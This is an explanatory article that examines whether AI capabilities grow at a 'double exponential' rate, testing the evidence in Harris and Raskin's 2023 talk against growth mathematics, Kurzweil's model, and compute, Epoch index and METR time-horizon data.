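# The claim that AI capabilities are growing at a "double exponential" rate

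## What Harris and Raskin said, and the evidence they gave

The claim that artificial intelligence is improving at a "double exponential" rate reached a wide public through "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave in March 2023. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, and many people already knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. In exponential growth, a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had applied the phrase to computing years earlier. Harris and Raskin tied it to one mechanism, AI systems that help make better AI systems.

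If AI capabilities grow exponentially, a government can measure the doubling time once and keep using it to plan. Under double exponential growth the doubling time shrinks, so a government relying on an old measurement will soon have less warning than it expects. Examples of fast progress alone cannot show that growth is double exponential, because AI progress may be fast without speeding up, or may speed up in some other pattern.

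Tristan Harris later told the podcaster Sam Harris, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that he and Raskin had interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023 and turned the results into a presentation. They showed it to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. In Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they said they wanted to close the gap between what the public hears from chief executives and what people close to the risks say in private. The best-known version comes from a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. A podcast version followed on 24 March. Fortune (2023) reported that the pair published an opinion piece in The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari the same day. The video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma*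 (2023), came out on 5 April and had more than 1.6 million views by 11 May.

### From a forecast to a description

In the first half of the talk, Harris and Raskin speak only of exponential growth. They attribute it to the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017 that lets one kind of model handle text, images, sound and much else. Fields that used to advance separately now share a method, so, in Harris's words, "everyone's contributing to one curve".

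Raskin moves from "exponential" to "double exponential" when he turns to models that produce their own training data. In The Singju Post's transcript, he places everything up to that point "on the exponential curve" and predicts that, "as this starts really coming online", self-improvement "is going to get us into a double exponential curve". A minute or two later, he calls the use of transcribed speech as training text another of "these double exponential kinds of moments". He then talks about the double exponential as if it is already happening. After describing how he had to check Twitter a couple of times a day to keep up with the field, he says, "This is what it feels like to live in the double exponential."

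Harris's "exponential on top of an exponential" instead refers to AI strengthening other arms races, such as the one to build biological weapons. This claim that AI speeds up other technologies does not require AI to speed up its own development. It also does not imply a double exponential without further argument, because multiplying two exponential trends produces only a steeper exponential.

Neither speaker says in these lines what quantity is growing. It could be computing power, test scores, or the number of users or research papers, and each of those has its own growth curve. Neither speaker gives a doubling time, past or present.

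Harris and Raskin acknowledged that the growth of new abilities "might tap out" and that an "AI winter", a long stall in progress, could follow. Raskin also said that a model he cited as evidence, which speeds up computer code, "hasn't yet fully been applied to itself". He said that the scenario AI researchers call take-off, in which a system smarter than people begins to improve itself, was a real concern but not the subject of the talk. This is odd, because his argument for the double exponential also relied on self-improvement.

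### Three exhibits on AI that improves AI

Raskin's main evidence is an experiment in which a language model learned from text it had written. The video's citation list links to the paper, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and sets of questions that had no answer key. PaLM wrote 32 worked solutions to each question. For each question, the researchers kept the solutions that reached the most common final answer and trained the model further on them. The method works because an answer that many solutions reach is more likely to be right.

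Accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, and the gains across six benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points. The same training text also helped smaller models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, trained on the large model's solutions, scored 57.4% on the mathematics problems when it gave one solution per question, slightly above the large model's 56.5% before its own extra training. Raskin's point therefore had some basis, since a model's output can improve that model and make a much smaller one nearly as good.

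Harris and Raskin, however, described a stronger method, in which the model works out which of its own data raise its test score and can then repeat the process "auto-recursively". Huang and colleagues filtered the data by majority vote, which does not check whether a given example helps, and their main results come from a single round. Raskin also presented the method as an answer to running out of data. When the model had to invent the questions too, from ten real ones, its score on the mathematics problems rose to 78.1%, and the gain was about half of what it had been with real questions.

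The experiment included only one round of self-training, so it can't show whether self-training makes the growth rate rise. For that, later rounds would have to bring larger gains than earlier ones, or bring them sooner. Results since 2023 have been mixed. Developers now routinely train models on the models' own solutions after a checker has verified them. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation trains indiscriminately on the output of the last.

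The citation list gives no source for the claim about code. Raskin dated the work to about three weeks before the talk and gave its result as 25% of code running 2.5 times faster. The source is probably *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Madaan, Shypula and colleagues, 2023), which reported results that fit this description in February 2023, though the match rests only on the date and the figures. The researchers collected pairs of programs in which one programmer had solved a problem and later solved it again with faster code, and used the pairs to teach language models to make similar edits. They then tried the models on 1,000 unseen programs, ran tests to check that the new versions still worked, and timed them.

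The figure in the talk matches one of the paper's results. A model called CodeGen sped up 25.6% of the Python programs, by a factor of about 2.5, when it had sixteen attempts at each program and the team kept the fastest correct one. With one attempt, it sped up 7.9%. In C++, where code already runs fast, it sped up only 4.3% of programs with sixteen attempts, by a factor of 1.28. The abstract is less precise than the results because it gives the higher figures for both languages, and Raskin may have relied on it.

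Even the higher figure amounts to a modest overall speedup. If four programs take equal time and one becomes 2.5 times faster, the four together still need 85% of the original time. The programs were also short (the Python ones averaged about 23 lines), and none of them was the software that trains or runs a language model, a gap Raskin acknowledged in his hedge. A second pass would probably bring a smaller gain because some edits can't be repeated, such as one in the paper that replaces a pair of nested loops with two built-in functions.

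Raskin's evidence included Whisper, a speech-to-text system that OpenAI released in 2022. He inferred that OpenAI built it because the company had used up the text on the internet and wanted transcripts of YouTube videos, podcasts and radio. "That's exactly what they did," he said, but the citation list includes no source for this. The New York Times later supported his guess, reporting in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video and had trained GPT-4 on the text. Still, transcription adds to the stock of training text only once. The growth rate would rise repeatedly only if each generation of models made new text available faster than the previous one did, and the archive of recorded speech is finite.

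### Two exhibits on the speed of progress

Raskin then moved from causes to results, starting with a forecast that was far too low. In August 2021, a machine-learning research group asked professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do over the next four years on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, but the actual score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. Raskin correctly reported that progress the forecasters expected to take four years took less than one.

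He did not mention the contest's other three benchmarks, where the results were less dramatic than in mathematics. On MMLU, a large set of school and professional exam questions, the best system scored 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. On a test of video recognition, the best system beat the forecast by about two points. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering, where the best system scored 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

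A missed forecast shows that progress was faster than people expected, but not that it was accelerating, because people can underestimate a steady trend as easily as an accelerating one. These forecasters had predicted acceleration on MATH, with larger gains each year up to 2025, but they expected the steepest gains too late. Raskin then predicted that AI would reach expert level that year, "probably 100% of these tests". On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. The best score rose by 43 points in the eleven months to June 2022, and by about 44 more in the next two and a half years. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so its curve flattens near the top whatever the underlying ability is doing. The slower rise therefore doesn't prove a slowdown in ability, and such scores are poor evidence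 for telling one kind of growth from another.

The last exhibit comes closest to evidence about a growth rate. Raskin showed a chart on which each coloured line stood for a test and a horizontal line marked human performance. He said AI took some 20 years to master the early tests, and by 2020 was "solving these tests pretty much as fast as we can create them". The citation list does not give the chart's source. It probably came from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on building better language benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic whom Raskin quotes immediately afterwards, had shared a chart from that paper on Twitter, but nothing confirms that Raskin used the same one.

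The pattern is well documented. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper on the same benchmarking platform, puts the time to saturation (the point at which top scores leave no room for improvement) at several years for older tests of handwriting, speech and image recognition. It was about one year for three newer language tests, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. A double exponential would produce shrinking intervals, but so would steady progress if researchers had begun to publish tests closer to what existing systems could do. How long a test takes to saturate depends on both its difficulty at launch and the speed of AI progress, and the chart does not separate the two.

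*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes some benchmarks where performance grows continuously, some where it stagnates, and some where it stagnates and then jumps. Researchers also often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely", according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examined popular language benchmarks. *Dynabench* itself notes that systems saturated GLUE within a year, but cites extensive evidence that those systems lacked the human-level command of language their scores suggested. The chart supports the view that progress on language tests sped up in the late 2010s. To establish a double exponential, Raskin would have needed to show that the intervals shrank by a constant factor in equal periods, on a fixed scale of difficulty, and he offered no such calculation.

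### Criticism, and how the argument has changed

Harris and Raskin can be criticized for asserting the double exponential without measuring it, but their early critics mostly objected to other claims. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticized the talk in April 2023 in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She argues that the speakers treat social media and AI as the proven cause of harms that have many causes. She also disputes their statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The survey behind it had 738 respondents, of whom 162 answered that question and 81 gave a figure of 10% or more. Half of those who answered did say roughly what Harris reported, but 81 people are weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession. When the journalist Kara Swisher raised a similar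 point, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*.

Weiss-Blatt does not discuss the phrase "double exponential". A newsletter from the same month, *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, quotes it scornfully and links it to the speakers' prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election", though the two claims are separate in the talk. The newsletter does not address whether the growth claim is true. Harris and Raskin do not address this either in their reply to objections, Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). They discuss five "myths", including that AI's benefits outweigh its harms and that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, but none about the rate of progress.

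Harris and Raskin's best defence is in the talk. Raskin's first statement was a forecast based on a feedback loop, which nobody can measure when it has barely started. Harris urged the audience to "skate to where the puck's going to be", and the MATH result gives that advice some support, since people who waited for the trend to become clear were off by years. This is a fair defence of the forecast and of taking precautions early, but not of the later statement that people were already living in the double exponential.

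The producers of *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026, chose AI as their next subject after watching the talk. Weiss-Blatt notes this in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, where she repeats her verdict on the talk. Harris and Raskin have since put more weight on competition between companies, the theme of the question-and-answer episode that the Center for Humane Technology released in 2025. They still make the feedback argument. In 2026 Raskin told the interviewer on Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI", almost word for word the line from 2023. In that passage Raskin describes a "recursive self-improvement loop", which begins once AI can automate coding, and an "explosion of intelligence" for whoever gets there first, but does not mention a double exponential. This is very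 close to the take-off scenario that Raskin had told the San Francisco audience they were not there to talk about.

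## What a double exponential is, and what it is not

Formulas based on the growth rate define the difference between exponential and double exponential growth exactly. The growth rate is how fast a quantity grows relative to its size, and it is easiest to count in doublings per year.

The formula for exponential growth is Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(gt), where Q₀ is the starting size, t is time in years and g is the constant growth rate.

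A double exponential is a constant raised to an exponential power: Q(t) = C × a^(b^t), where a and b are greater than 1 and C sets the scale. The growth rate rises by a factor of b every year, and the doubling time shrinks by the same factor.

Superexponential growth is a broader category that includes any growth whose growth rate rises over time, so it has no single formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives an example that is not a double exponential. A measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month, rather than by a fixed factor as in a double exponential.

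Hyperbolic growth also belongs to this family. Its growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's own size. The formula is Q(t) = c / (T − t)^(1/p), where p is that power, c is a constant and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. When p is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. A double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, because its growth rate rises only with the number of doublings so far. The difference between the two can be small. Ord shows that a quantity Q grows double exponentially if it increases at the rate Q × log Q, but reaches infinity at a finite date if the rate is Q^1.001. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to actually become infinite. Modellers expect the formula to stop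 fitting some time before then.

### The same five years at different growth rates

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. Its size after five years depends on whether and how its growth rate changes after that.

| Pattern | Doublings in each year | Total doublings | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 32 |
| Exponential with one step up | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 256 |
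| Superexponential, rate rises by one each year | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 32,768 |
| Double exponential, rate doubles each year | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

In the last row, the quantity doubles about every 23 days by the fifth year. The last two rows are identical for the first two years, reaching 8 at the end of the second. Growth in the second row speeds up only once, then continues as an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time. Someone who compared that row's first and fourth years would correctly conclude that growth had accelerated, but a forecast of two billion would be far too high.

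### Two exponentials multiplied

People often call growth "double exponential" because two things are growing exponentially at once. But the product of two exponentials is an ordinary exponential. If the computing power used to train AI grows fourfold each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go three times as far each year, the combined effect grows twelvefold each year, because 4^t × 3^t = 12^t. The two growth rates add up to a constant rate of about 3.6 doublings per year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines growth in hardware, investment and algorithms into a single yearly rate in the same way.

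Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described growth of this kind in a September 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said OpenAI was going through "two exponentials". Its number of customers was growing exponentially, and so was the computation behind each use, because models had begun to reason before answering. Total computation is the product of the two, so it grows as a single, steeper exponential. Huang correctly said that the two compound, and he did not call the result a double exponential. In *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave rough figures for a similar pair. He said that over two years the computation needed for the work had risen about 10,000 times and usage about 100 times, so demand had risen a million times. If he is right, demand doubled about ten times a year, which is extraordinary, but one figure for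 one period is not enough to tell whether the rate was rising.

Harris's phrase in the 2023 talk, "an exponential on top of an exponential", would describe a double exponential only if one exponential drove the growth rate of the other. For example, if a technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people working on it, and that number doubles every year, the growth rate also doubles every year, as in the last row of the table. Harris would have needed to argue that AI similarly multiplies the growth rates of the arms races he described by the same factor every year.

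Elon Musk left the same gap in 2017, at a conference about the International Space Station. Crosbie quotes him in *Elon Musk Explains How A.I. is Advancing "Like a Tidal Wave"* as saying that AI had "a double exponential at work", by which he meant exponential growth in both hardware and the software talent going into the field. Multiplying these two exponentials gives a plain exponential. Musk's claim could still be true if progress per year depended on the number of programmers, as in the imagined technology, but he did not say that it did.

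### How to recognise one in data

The usual first step is to plot the quantity on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples. Exponential growth makes a straight line, and superexponential growth bends upward. An upward bend rules out a steady exponential but is consistent with every kind of superexponential growth. Even adding two exponentials produces a bend. The total follows the slower one at first, then curves upward as the faster one takes over, and ends up straight again.

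The second step is to calculate the growth rate for each period and plot its logarithm against time. For a double exponential, the points must lie on a rising straight line. If the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, the curve flattens, and if growth is hyperbolic, it gets steeper. A single jump in the growth rate gives two flat stretches, the second higher than the first.

Identifying a double exponential takes at least three successive growth rates, and so at least four measurements of the quantity, because a straight line passes through any two points. If the quantity doubled once in the first year and twice in the second, two doublings in the third year would suggest a single step up in the rate, three a steady rise, and four a double exponential. This minimum assumes perfect data. Real measurements are noisy, so telling these curves apart would take many more of them.

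A short data series can leave even simpler questions unsettled, such as whether growth is exponential at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR describes the trend as exponential. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a February 2026 paper, instead fits METR's data with an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The paper acknowledges that it is not clear progress will plateau, and that the dataset was too small to hold any of it back for checking the fit. An S-curve looks much like an exponential until about halfway up, so a few years of data may fit both.

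### Kurzweil's derivation

Ray Kurzweil set out a mechanism and data for double exponential growth two decades before the talk. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart. He expected a straight line but got an upward curve. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

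His explanation starts with two quantities, computing power per dollar (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design the next ones, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth at the constant rate c₁c₂.

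Kurzweil then adds spending on computers (N), which he takes to be growing exponentially as well. Knowledge now builds up in proportion to all the computing people buy, N × V, which gives dW/dt = c₁c₂NW. The growth rate is now c₁c₂N, which rises exponentially because N does, so the curve is a double exponential.

The essay's setup is sound, but its algebra goes wrong at the end. The final formula, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of t². Ord's example is the same type of curve, with a growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each year. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). There he also considered hyperbolic growth but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

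The curve he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential, but its growth rate rises slowly. Speed per thousand dollars is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century and takes about 57 years to double. His three doubling times roughly pass the test for data. If they apply to 1930, 1958 and the mid-1990s, the growth rate rose by about 1.5% a year over the first interval and 1.9% a year over the second. But the test needs at least three figures, and these three are rounded. Over five or ten years, nobody could tell this curve from an exponential.

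Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally, with one doubling of progress in fourteen years, the next in seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite at the end of them. The objection is fair for a hyperbolic curve, but the curve Kurzweil fitted to computing stays finite at every date.

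A better objection is that his model assumes discoveries never get harder to make, since each unit of computing adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. The model also requires spending to keep growing exponentially. If spending levelled off, N would become a constant and growth would be an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil was also sometimes unclear about the mechanism. *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004) repeats that growing resources bring a "second level of exponential growth", then adds that each chip doubles in power every year while the number of chips also grows exponentially. Multiplying those two trends gives a single exponential.

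Harris and Raskin may have picked up the phrase from Kurzweil, directly or indirectly, but no known evidence links the 2023 talk to his work. Their argument also differs from his on the main point, which is the cause of the double exponential. Kurzweil's model has a loop equivalent to theirs, in which computers help design better computers, but it produces only an ordinary exponential. The second level of exponential growth in his model comes from money.

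### Capability has no natural unit

All of this assumes a quantity with an agreed scale, such as dollars or arithmetic operations. The ability of an AI system has no such scale. Ord illustrates the problem with chess. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to say either that its rating is growing linearly or that its odds are growing exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

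Taking a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential. Data that show exponential growth in AI capability can therefore be made to show double exponential growth by using the exponential of the original measure as the new scale. The claim has no definite meaning unless the speaker names both the quantity and the unit.

Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to this choice. Ord points out that if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. The exception is a scale with a ceiling, such as accuracy, where the average time between a system's mistakes could become infinite because its accuracy had reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task rather than unlimited intelligence.

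Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, uses the problem of scale to argue that AI progress is better described as linear. He says capability rises with the logarithm of the resources put into it, and those resources are growing exponentially. If a score rises by the same number of points each time computing power doubles, and computing power doubles at regular intervals, the score rises in a straight line over time. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* supports the logarithmic premise with a chart of one model's accuracy on hard school mathematics. The points form a straight line only because the axis for computing power is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

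Nesov expects progress to slow, perhaps to a third of its current speed after about 2029 to 2032, when spending on AI can no longer grow at its present pace. He expects it to continue at the slower rate because cheaper hardware would still supply exponentially more computing power. On this view, even if resources grew at a true double exponential rate, capability would grow only exponentially.

His argument is a useful correction for anyone who assumes that exponential growth in spending means exponential growth in ability, but it depends on the choice of scale as much as the view he opposes does. He says it is not quantitative. Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. Nesov also makes an exception for METR's time horizon,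 which is measured in hours of human work. He accepts that its growth looks at least exponential.

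## What compute and capability trends show

The easiest place to look for a double exponential is in the inputs to AI, because computing power, unlike ability, has an agreed unit. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report that the computation used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or 2.0 to 2.4 times a year. This matches a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch is probably the original source. O'Neill and colleagues calculated their doubling times by fitting exponential curves to past data. Such a fit gives one growth rate for the whole period, so it can show that growth was fast but not whether it was speeding up.

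Over the longer record, growth in training compute has clearly sped up once. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The growth rate therefore rose from 0.6 to about 2 doublings per year. Epoch's 2024 estimate is about the same, whereas under double exponential growth the rate would have kept rising.

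Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed. In 2023, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a drop from 2.6 to 1.3 doublings per year. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. A developer can still train a much larger model by giving it a bigger share of the available chips, but only until there are no more to allocate. Raw arithmetic speed also understates what newer chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but one year of data can't show whether growth is accelerating.

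Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 2.4 to 0.9 doublings of efficiency per year, which is wide enough to hide a large change in the rate. O'Neill and colleagues report that the size of the smallest model that can pass a given hard test halves every three months. That rate is faster, but it isn't directly comparable, because a small model can take a lot of computation to train. Adding Ho's central estimate to the growth in training computation gives 3.5 to 3.9 doublings of effective compute per year. This is very fast exponential growth, but none of these figures shows the rate rising.

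Developers have also begun to publish pretraining loss, one measure of what the inputs produce. It records how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), released the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, a month after OpenAI released its own. Loss falls over time in both curves, but it cannot fall below a limit set by the unpredictability of the text itself. It also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and error that turned language models into reasoning models.

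### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids the 100% ceiling on benchmark scores by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(a × (C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Models can be tested on different sets of benchmarks as long as the sets overlap enough, and harder benchmarks extend the scale upward as models saturate the old ones.

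The index is a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in the odds of a correct answer on any one benchmark. The slope of the line represents the growth rate.

The slope has risen at least once. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year after. Bogaart and colleagues date the start of the faster rate to late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was about constant before and after. This pattern resembles exponential growth with a single increase in the growth rate.

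There may since have been a second step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress at the company, at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

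Nostalgebraist argues that this is the same step as the first, taken later by a second company. The 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI's models, which held the record at the time. Anthropic's models did not accelerate in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025, and then overtook OpenAI's. If each company sped up once by a factor of two, progress at the frontier is twice as fast as it was before 2024, not four times. The argument is persuasive on the shape of the curve, although the data for any one company are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

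A rough calculation does not show whether growth has kept accelerating since 2024. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher 15 months later, which gives a slope of about 19 points a year. The slope would be about 15 if it had not changed since 2024, and a little over 20 if it had kept rising at the pace of the first jump. The estimate rests on two models, one of them above the trend, so it is too weak to distinguish these cases. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model that improved Epoch's estimates of uncertainty but hardly changed frontier scores.

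### METR's time horizons

METR's measure uses a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time people who complete them. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success is σ(β × (log h − log t)), where t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for the task, not how long the model works.

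*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbolic curve, but the exponential fitted substantially better than either. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). It did not remeasure the models from before 2023, so the longest trend combines old results with new ones.

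| METR's estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | about 7 months | 1.7 |
| January 2026, long trend | 2019 to late 2025 | 228, with old results before 2023 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| January 2026, recent models | 2023 to late 2025 | 228 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| January 2026, newest models | 2024 to late 2025 | 228 | 89 days | 4.1 |

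On 20 November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings per year. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

The headline doubling times of seven months, a little over four months and 3.6 months fail the conditions of the three-rate test, although they look like a steady acceleration. They are not successive growth rates, because the first averages over all the years since 2019, including those that make up the second. The tasks also changed. With no new models, the new tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate by about a quarter. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The rise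 in November from 2.8 to 3.3 doublings per year is smaller than the rise caused by the change of tasks, and 3.3 is within the January estimate's 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.4.

The evidence for one acceleration is better. On the original tasks, METR's interval for the whole period since 2019 is 1.6 to 2.3 doublings per year, which only just touches the interval for models since 2023. The longer period includes the years since 2023, so the true change was probably larger than this comparison shows. The fastest figure in the table, 4.1, comes from so few models that METR gives no interval for it, and the later update did not support it.

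Comparing separate years is a fairer test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, or 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings per year. The rate rises each time, but a gradual move from one steady rate to another would produce the same pattern. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

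The uncertainty in estimates for single models is large enough to hide the pattern. On METR's larger task set, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, a rate of 3.2 doublings per year. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which would give a rate between 2.0 and 4.8 doublings per year even if the 60-minute figure were exact.

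### How far the doubling times can be trusted

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people's times vary widely and METR has often had to guess them. It had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

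This is expected on a logarithmic chart, where an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one such bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

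Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

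This could explain part of the apparent acceleration. On METR's larger task set, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in early 2023, so the recent trend begins near the bottom of the easy part of the scale. But growth did not slow when models reached the harder part. The horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025, entirely within that harder part, which suggests that underlying ability was improving at least as fast as before.

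*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes that AI capabilities grow superexponentially and presents a method for detecting such growth, but tests the method only on simulated data. The method detected 85% to 95% of the simulated "jolts", depending on the noise, and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases. Orban writes that empirical validation "awaits suitable longitudinal data", although his discussion section describes the results as support for the hypothesis.

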